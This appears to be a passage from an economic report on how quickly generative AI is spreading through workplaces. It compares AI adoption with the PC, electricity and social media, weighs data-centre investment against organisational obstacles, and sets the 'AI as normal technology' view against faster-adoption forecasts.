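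These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) dates the PC from 1977, when the first models for ordinary buyers appeared. Starting from the release of IBM's PC in 1981 would make adoption four years faster. The internet could be dated from 1983, when its modern technical standards came into use, or from about 1995, when it opened fully to business. About 41.5% of American households had internet access in 2000, 17 years after the first date and about five years after the second.

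AI has several possible birthdays too. The table starts with the launch of ChatGPT, then with 2020, when OpenAI first opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers, and then with 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It compares the share of American workers using generative AI for their job in May 2026 with the share using a computer at work at the same age, counting from 1981. (The computer shares are interpolated from Census Bureau surveys, which found about 25% in 1984, 37% in 1989 and 47% in 1993.)

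| Start date for generative AI | Age in May 2026 | Workers using generative AI | Workers using a computer at the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 3.5 years | 45% | 26% |
| June 2020 | 5.9 years | 45% | 32% |
| June 2017 | 8.9 years | 45% | 39% |

Generative AI is ahead of the PC on all three start dates, but its lead shrinks from 19 points to 6 depending on the date. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues found that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. AI has since pulled ahead, though not by much if its adoption is counted from the introduction of the transformer. Counting the PC's adoption from 1977 would widen AI's lead again.

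The launch of ChatGPT is the most useful start date for testing the effect of data-centre spending, because that is when people could first use what the data centres now supply. This date leaves out the decades of research that made the product possible. Earlier AI systems, such as those that recommend films or detect card fraud, had been in use for years.

The comparison with electricity is even rougher. In 1899, 16 years after the first factories used electric motors, motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery. AI assisted with 6.3% of work hours after three and a half years. AI adoption therefore also looks faster when measured by intensity of use, but changing a factory's source of power is a much bigger change than asking a chatbot to tidy an email.

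### Free access on existing networks

An IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money. Most people who tried ChatGPT paid nothing and already owned a phone or computer with an internet connection. AI has spread quickly partly because of 40 years of spending on those earlier technologies.

A better comparison might be with social media, which also cost users nothing. The Pew Research Center found that 5% of American adults used it in 2005 and 50% in 2011, about eight years after the first large sites appeared. More than half of adults under 65 were using generative AI after about two and a half years. AI still spread faster, but the gap is much smaller than with the PC, and smartphones were rare when social media began.

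Some of the heaviest users have no employer to buy AI for them. CX Network reports OECD figures showing that three quarters of students aged 16 and over used generative AI, compared with 41.1% of employed people. Free access is expensive to provide, and investors can claim some credit for it because they pay for the computing behind each answer, as a government would if it gave out vouchers.

Schubert (2026) found in *Organizational Technology Ladders* that earlier digital investment also matters for AI adoption inside firms. During the pandemic, some firms had to offer more remote work because competitors for the same workers did. For every 10 percentage points more remote hiring in 2021 and 2022, the share of a firm's job advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 was 0.4 percentage points higher. Schubert attributes this to remote work, which had made firms hire technical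 staff and move their data and systems online. No one had paid them to do this in preparation for generative AI. Job advertisements miss informal use, and the method assumes that pressure from rival employers affected AI hiring only through remote work.

### Intensity: wide but shallow use

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten main tasks in their occupation they did and which of those they used AI for. In four fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but usage exceeded 70% in only one sixth of occupations and for no single task. People doing nearly the same work in the same job therefore differ widely in whether they use AI.

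Those differences can't come from a shortage of data centres, because everyone in the survey could use the same free products. Bick and colleagues think learning is one cause. Workers who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, and using it at work seems to lead to using it at home. If so, people will use AI more as they gain experience.

Records from AI companies show much faster growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text produced by ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, measured in tokens (pieces of words). Output rose about fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers. This is the clearest sign that the new computing capacity is being used.

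The fourfold rise in text overstates the rise in useful work, because newer models write longer answers and work through more steps before replying, and people ask for more when the extra text is free to them. Over roughly the same nine months, the share of all American work hours saved by AI rose from 1.8% to 2.2%, an increase of about a fifth. The two figures cover different people, since OpenAI's business customers are larger and spend more on research than other firms. Chatterji and all four co-authors were also working for OpenAI as staff or contractors. These caveats do not easily explain such a large gap between the two figures.

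Chat records also give a distorted picture of what people do. OpenAI classified more than 15% of chats as editing written material, a task in the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Most of those chats were probably part of other work, such as writing a legal document or a research report, but the software had no information about the user's occupation.

Use varies even more between countries. At least 700 million people used a leading AI system every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In Anthropic's records, people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, and people in India 0.27 times as much. AI reached all these countries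 within days, so the difference is in how much people use it, as it was for most earlier technologies.

### Payoff: small gains so far

People who use AI at work each week save about 5.5% of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, if their survey answers are accurate. Averaged across all workers, the share of hours saved grew by about 0.5 percentage points a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. If workers spent all the saved time working, that would add about half a point to annual productivity growth, which averaged about 1.5% in the United States from 2007 to 2019.

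The survey answers could overstate or understate the time AI saves. The highest option is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saved five hours gives the same answer as someone whose AI agent saved them 30. People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research group METR timed experienced programmers, who took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but people presumably judge their own speed the same way.

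Experiments on single tasks find larger gains. In one study, customer-support staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced gained the most. Effects on whole firms are harder to find. In early 2026 Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives rarely measure productivity carefully, so they may have missed some gains.

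The best evidence of a productivity J-curve in AI, in which productivity falls before it rises, comes from American manufacturing. Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, when factories used AI mainly for tasks such as inspecting parts and predicting breakdowns. Adopters became less productive at first, by about 1.3 percentage points on average. When the researchers adjusted for the tendency of firms that expected to benefit to adopt AI, the estimated loss was around 60 points, which is so large that it probably applies to only a few unusual firms. Factories that had adopted early later grew faster than the others.

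Older factories lost the most. Many stopped using established management practices, such as tracking production targets, after adopting AI, and this accounted for nearly a third of their losses. This closely resembles General Motors' experience in the 1980s, although the study can't show how much of the dip will recur with chatbots, which need no new cameras or sensors. Adopting industrial AI sooner would have brought forward both the dip and the recovery.

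Esposito and Zhang compared American industries by how much of their work language models could do, and found no difference in job creation or job losses through the first quarter of 2026. Their model predicts this result if AI spreads over several years, because firms then have time to adjust. But they point out that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025, according to an estimate that Wachter and Wachter cite. This contribution comes from building data centres and would appear even if no one used them, so it doesn't measure the economic benefits of using AI.

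### What governments have done

China's government set its targets for AI agents and devices in an August 2025 plan. The state-run China Internet Network Information Center reported that the number of people using generative AI rose from 249 million in December 2024 to 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million in December 2025. Three quarters of that year's growth came before the plan. This early growth followed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot became very popular in January. Earlier state support for computing and research may have helped, but the plan can't have caused this early growth.

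South Korea's government roughly tripled its AI budget for 2026, to about 10 trillion won ($7 billion), and agreed to buy tens of thousands of advanced chips from Nvidia. Microsoft estimated that the share of working-age South Koreans using AI had already risen from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, one of the largest increases in any country. It credited government policy, models that had become better at Korean, and the popularity of using ChatGPT to turn photographs into cartoons. The 2026 budget came too late to explain the increase, and the cartoon trend required no government spending.

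Singapore has concentrated on helping firms adopt AI. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* describes 19 organisations that do this, based mainly on interviews in 2022. AI Singapore, a national programme, provided six of the seven kinds of help in the study, including paying part of the cost of projects and training engineers. In Singapore's official survey, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger firms from 44% to 62.5%. This growth was faster than in the EU and fits a policy aimed at smaller firms. But it coincided with the arrival of cheap generative AI, and no one has compared firms that received help with similar firms that didn't.

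The EU wants 75% of firms to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The share of firms using AI rose to 20% in 2025, but Eurostat collects most of its answers in the first half of the year, so the rise came too soon for the money to have caused it. That year, 42% of Danish firms used AI but only about 5% of Romanian firms did, although the same products were on sale in both countries.

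American AI policy has focused on supply. In CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl call this a "build-first" strategy and argue that the government should do more to help firms adopt AI. They propose paying universities to train young people to help local businesses use it. A federal network, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, already does something similar for small manufacturers, with more than 1,450 advisers across the country. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed ending the network's federal funding.

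### Which limits the money has relaxed

Data-centre spending most directly addresses the limit on computing supply, and supply is still short. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand exceeded what the company could provide, as Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 48% in a year, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. So customers are taking up the new capacity quickly, unlike much of the fibre laid in the 1990s.

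But some of those buyers are AI companies themselves. Wachter and Wachter base their forecast of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on promises to supply computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies use it to train new models as well as to serve customers, and they pay for much of it with investors' money. So a sold-out data centre doesn't prove that ordinary firms want that much AI.

The price of using AI models fell steeply before the largest increases in spending. Stanford University's AI Index found that the cost of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, largely because researchers built smaller and more efficient models. Lower prices may not be what businesses need most. Appel and colleagues found that businesses that connect Claude to their own software were only weakly sensitive to price, and that their most common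 tasks tended to cost more than the others. These findings come from comparing different tasks at one time, so they can't show how businesses would respond if every price fell.

Better models may be the most valuable thing the money has bought. Bengio and colleagues report that models continue to improve with more computing power, both in training and when answering. If an agent can do a whole job where an earlier model could only draft a paragraph, some firms will adopt it even though they had no use for a cheaper version of the earlier model. Agents could also reduce the need for complements, since they can do some of the work of connecting systems and organising data. The effect of better models on adoption is hard to measure because prices have fallen and capacity has grown at the same time.

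### Which limits remain

Many of the remaining obstacles are inside the customer's organisation. To do complex work, a model needs information that is often scattered across old systems or known only to employees. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms may have to make costly changes to their data and organisation to collect it. Organisations in the OECD study said that managers often couldn't tell whether AI would pay for itself, and underestimated how much the work would have to change.

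Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use AI much less than expected from its abilities. They suggest that limited technical skills and rules on compliance and privacy hold these workers back. Liability may have a similar effect in work that involves care or safety, because a person still has to answer for a mistake. Workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs use AI more than expected, which is consistent with the same explanation.

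Electricity and local consent limit the supply of data-centre capacity. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, reports that companies had more than 23 gigawatts of capacity under construction, roughly the output of 23 large nuclear reactors. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was a shortage of powered buildings to put chips in, not a shortage of chips. A year later Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

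Many residents object to the noise, water use and higher electricity bills they expect from data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. More money can pay for power plants and compensate neighbours, but permits and grid connections still take time.

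### Engineers for hire

AI companies have started to spend money on helping customers put AI to use. They send "forward-deployed engineers", a role that the software company Palantir made popular, to work inside a customer's business and connect AI to its data and routines. In December 2025 Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude with clients.

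In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate company for this work with more than $4 billion from investment firms and other partners. The same month, Anthropic announced a similar venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, reportedly worth about $1.5 billion and aimed mainly at medium-sized businesses. The investment firms own many such businesses, so they can bring in customers as well as money. As owners, they can also put more pressure on these businesses to reorganise than a software seller can.

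Together the two ventures have about $5.5 billion, less than 1% of the four largest spenders' planned capital spending for 2026. The comparison overstates the imbalance, because customers pay for most of the reorganisation through staff time and consultants' fees, and much of that spending doesn't appear in national statistics. But engineering work is also harder to expand than data centre capacity. Goel and Pearl note that outside software development, AI systems often have to be heavily customised for each firm, so what an engineer learns at one customer only partly carries over to the next.

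Detroit Edison's engineers are a good precedent for the approach, but electric utilities had far more success with firms that were building new premises. OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers will mostly work in firms with existing systems and habits.

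## Forecasting how fast AI will spread

Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy range from a few years to several decades. Most forecasters expect AI models to keep improving. They disagree more about how quickly companies, hospitals and government offices will adopt AI, since scattered data, old routines and legal duties still hold back its use there.

### The debate over "normal technology"

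The best-known case that AI will take decades to spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and customers adopt the products and change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit. The last one depends on how fast people and institutions change, so better methods alone don't speed it up much.

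Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, think that sufficiently capable AI would escape those limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that such AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to its own use, while competition would push firms and governments to let it.

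| Premise | Narayanan and Kapoor | Aschenbrenner and Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving quickly | Yes | Yes, and AI will speed up AI research |
| AI can fit itself into an organisation | Only in part | Yes, once it is capable enough |
| Better AI can overcome legal and social limits | No, these change at a human pace | Largely, with help from competition |
| Past technologies are a good guide | Yes, unless there is a sharp break | No, because none could install itself |

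The two sides largely agree that AI will keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already warned readers not to join their side just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Benchmark scores can't confirm or refute their claim, because it is about the delay between AI gaining abilities and those abilities having an effect on the world.

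### Can AI do its own integration?

Factory owners needed engineers to redesign their plants around electric motors, but an AI agent might be able to do the comparable work itself by reading a firm's old software, moving the data, writing new procedures and testing them. Aschenbrenner calls the end point a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on much as it hires someone who works from home. He expected such agents to arrive while firms were still struggling with weaker models. In his view, today's small productivity gains are poor evidence about what comes next.

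Davidson's argument is mainly about AI companies. In his model, AI that does part of the research speeds up the next round of research, so AI might go from slightly helping researchers to replacing them in a few years. This is a reason to expect much more capable AI soon, but not to expect hospitals to use it quickly.

The best recent evidence for the fast view comes from software. METR, a research group, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take people. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In April 2026, agents reached three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Longer tasks matter for integration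 because an agent that can work alone for a week takes up much less of the customer's time than one that needs checking every half hour.

But programmers can test code as soon as an agent writes it, while there is no quick test of whether a reorganised billing department works well. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. They asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That is a demanding test, since leading AI conferences also reject about three quarters of papers by people. Still, integration looks more like open-ended research than like a coding exercise, so the result is evidence against AI already being able to do it.

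Other delays have little to do with intelligence. A drug trial takes years partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Kapoor and colleagues argue that enthusiasts tend to ignore these trials, while sceptics tend to treat their length as fixed, when governments could ask which parts could safely go faster. The COVID-19 vaccine trials support this argument, because companies overlapped the phases and finished within a year. So money and political will can shorten some institutional delays, although in this case the pandemic justified the cost.

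In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do. If it does, he thinks, almost by definition no jobs will be left. He overlooks that AI may be able to do a job without being allowed to do it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that self-driving cars still face resistance although they are safer than human drivers. Those who expect fast adoption can reply that such resistance fades when a neighbouring city or a rival firm gains from the technology. That seems likely for products that people can compare easily, but less likely for courts, schools and other services where few customers can switch.

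### How investment enters a forecast

Some forecasters treat investment as an input. In models like Davidson's, spending buys computing power, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. In such a model, more money almost automatically brings powerful AI sooner. Sarma and colleagues note that the results depend mainly on how fast, and how far, AI can take over research tasks. Both are very uncertain, and no outside group has systematically tested the model.

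More investment doesn't always make growth faster or smoother. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) modelled how supply, demand and investment affect one another. Investment adds supply, and sales attract more investment but also use up demand, which takes time to recover. If investment is high enough, supply overshoots and the market goes through repeated booms and slumps. These cycles become irregular when many related technologies influence one another. Roman and Bertolotti compared the model with trading in digital collectibles, a speculative market. The model also assumes that buyers are satisfied for a while after each purchase, whereas firms that adopt AI have so far tended to use more of it. It is therefore stronger evidence that a slump could happen than that one is coming.

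Wachter and Wachter reason backwards, from spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. The five largest AI investors spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that sum was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. Now suppose AI becomes G times as productive, so the firms want G times as much equipment. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 they would spend, in billions of dollars:

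620 × [0.25 + (G − 1) + 0.75 × G]

The 0.25 is spending to replace old equipment that wears out in the first year, G − 1 is spending on expansion, and 0.75 × G is spending on three years of replacement at the new size. Actual and forecast spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives a G of about 2.7.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, that jump alone makes GDP about 5% larger by 2030. The model also allows for another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a 50% chance. One extra jump raises the gain to about 20%, and two raise it to 58%. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest uncertainty, not because they estimated it, so much of the range from 5% to 58% comes from an assumption. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu added up the tasks AI could do and estimated in 2024 that it would raise productivity by about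 0.7% over ten years.

Their method measures what managers believe. They acknowledge that the managers could be caught up in a bubble, or racing for a market that only a few of them can win. The same reasoning would have been badly wrong about Britain's railways in the 1840s. The surge in investment would have implied an enormous gain in productivity, but revenue per mile fell.

The model also leaves out the time customers take to reorganise. In the model, AI companies' output rises as soon as AI becomes more productive, and again when they have installed more equipment. But a server that lasts four years has to earn back its cost in about four years, so investors are betting that they won't have to wait 20 years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, investors will probably lose money on much of this spending, unless light use of AI pays well enough.

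Sarma and colleagues add that the firms spending the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts, and that some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind. These firms' investment therefore doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. It would also be circular to treat heavy spending as proof that AI will spread quickly and then credit the spending for the speed.

### Choosing the comparison technologies

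Investment can also affect a forecast through the forecaster's choice of earlier technologies to compare with AI. This choice matters a great deal, because past adoption lags varied more between technologies than between countries. For each technology, the table gives the delay between its first commercial use and the surge in American productivity that economists link to it, and the date reached by adding that delay to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

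| Comparison | First commercial use | Surge begins, roughly | Delay | Same delay for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 1883 | 1920 | 37 years | 2059 |
| Computers, from the first commercial models | 1951 | 1995 | 44 years | 2066 |
| Computers, from the IBM PC | 1981 | 1995 | 14 years | 2036 |

The last two rows describe the same surge in productivity but lead to forecasts 30 years apart. It makes sense to compare ChatGPT to the PC if it is the mass-market version of a technology that already existed, and to the first commercial computers if today's AI is still an early, awkward form of what will follow.

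Past investment booms don't make the forecast any clearer. Wachter and Wachter call the American railway boom the closest precedent for today's AI construction. By their figures, American income per person rose 2.8-fold in the 60 years from 1850 to 1910, and many things besides railways contributed. South Korea's rose 13-fold in 30 years, but the country was copying technology that others had already perfected.

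Some critics reject all comparisons between AI and earlier technologies. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* considers even the Industrial Revolution too small a comparison. When machines replaced physical labor, people could move to mental work, but it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced that too.

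If AI is a drop-in worker, hiring may be a better comparison than the adoption of any machine. A new employee usually becomes useful within months, and the firm doesn't have to rebuild its offices first. But firms already know how to supervise employees, check their references and hold them responsible for mistakes. They would have to learn to do this for AI agents, and a firm that took on thousands at once would need a new way of managing them.

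### Adding up the stages

How much investment speeds up adoption depends on which stages it shortens. Suppose a technology needs 6 years of infrastructure building, 4 years to spread and 10 years for users to reorganise, or 20 years in all. If investment halved only the infrastructure stage, the total would fall to 17 years, and even building the infrastructure instantly would leave 14. Halving both the infrastructure and reorganisation stages would cut the total to 12 years.

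In practice, the stages overlap. Suppose the technology starts to spread when half of the infrastructure is ready, and users start to reorganise two years later. The infrastructure is then built from year 0 to year 6, the technology spreads from year 3 to year 7, and users reorganise from year 5 to year 15.

| | Stages in sequence | Stages overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 20 years | 15 years |
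| Infrastructure time halved | 17 years | 13.5 years |
| Infrastructure and reorganisation time both halved | 12 years | 8.5 years |

With the overlap, halving the infrastructure stage saves 1.5 years instead of 3, because users no longer have to wait for all of it. If users could begin to reorganise on day one, with no new infrastructure at all, building faster would save nothing. Halving reorganisation saves 5 years in either column, because it is the last stage to finish. (All of these durations are illustrative. Some of AI's infrastructure, such as the internet, was in place before the spending began.)

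The same numbers can be used to estimate how much time AI would save by doing its own integration. Suppose 6 of the 10 years of reorganisation are technical work, such as connecting systems and cleaning data, and AI does this ten times faster, in 0.6 years. The other 4 years, for decisions, negotiations and approvals, stay the same, so reorganisation takes 4.6 years. If money also halves the infrastructure stage, the whole process takes 11.6 years with the stages in sequence. Adoption as quick as the fast view predicts would require those 4 years to shrink too.

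New firms could shorten the delays in adopting AI. A company that starts with AI has no old routines to replace, just as new factories in the 1920s could be designed around electric motors. Its rivals would have to adapt or close. Competition of this kind raised productivity in French cotton spinning, but it took decades. This process might be faster in software, where a new firm needs little equipment, than in hospitals or power companies.

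### How recent forecasts fared

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts that he and others had made over the previous 18 months. He concluded that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little. The size of the error depended on what people were forecasting.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
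| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now (most forecasters) | Not large | Not large |

Forecasters made their largest errors about what AI can do. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, but by less. They underestimated use at work only modestly in absolute terms, and most were right that the wider economy would barely change.

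Much faster progress in AI therefore didn't produce similarly fast gains for its users. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but so would Aschenbrenner, who expects the large gains only when agents can work with little help. We can't tell from the revenue figures which view is right either. Revenue of $100 billion a year equals only about 0.3% of American GDP, and it comes from customers in many countries. It also measures what customers spend, which may be more or less than what they gain.

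Todd thinks his forecast that AI will help with 12% of work tasks by 2027 could still be on track, but surveys of American workers suggest otherwise. AI assisted with 6.3% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2026. If this is comparable with the 5.7% for the end of 2025, the share is growing by about 1.2 points a year and would reach roughly 8% at the end of 2027.

Forecasters have also done better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in another survey was 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%. It was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Those forecasts covered only one year. Small errors about the rate of progress grow over longer periods, so a forecast for 2035 deserves much less confidence than one for next year,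 whichever side makes it.

The most aggressive forecast did fairly well too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it predicted. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But so far the scenario has mostly been tested on AI's abilities and sales, and its success there is weak evidence about how quickly hospitals or insurers will change.

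Expert surveys are a poor guide to adoption. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all jobs. The survey asked them to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than any view of how fast AI will spread. Sarma and colleagues, however, treat the later date as including the time needed to put AI to use.

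### What would favour one side

User numbers, capital spending, benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue can all rise quickly under either view, so the useful indicators are those for which the two sides expect different results.

| Indicator | If AI does its own integration | If institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours that AI saves | Jumps after a big improvement in agents | Keeps rising slowly and steadily |
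| Engineers and consultants needed per customer | Falls with each generation of models | Stays about the same or rises |
| Gap in AI use between large and small firms | Closes, as small firms no longer need technical staff | Persists for many years |
| Gains in old firms and new ones | Arrive at about the same time | Arrive in new firms first |
| Use in heavily regulated work, such as medicine | Catches up with use in software | Waits for changes in rules and liability |
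| Open-ended projects by agents | Experts accept the results | Experts keep finding serious faults |

The number of engineers per customer may be the most revealing of these, but nobody publishes it. OpenAI and Anthropic set up companies in 2026 to send engineers to customers, which suggests that their models can't yet integrate themselves. If those companies grow as fast as AI sales, human labour is still limiting adoption. If sales grow much faster, AI or the customers' own staff are taking over the work.

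Both sides can explain away evidence against their forecasts. People who expect AI to spread quickly can always say that it isn't capable enough yet. On the other side, Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress could slow, continue or speed up dramatically by 2030, so a discontinuity isn't a remote possibility.

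A fair test therefore needs thresholds that both sides accept in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines: agents completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. The test could then track the share of American work hours that AI saves, which would reach about 4% by the end of 2029 at its recent pace. If agents pass both thresholds by 2027 and the share is still near 4% two years later, it will be hard to argue that capable AI spreads through workplaces on its own. If the share is 10% or more, it will be hard to argue that institutions determine how fast AI spreads.
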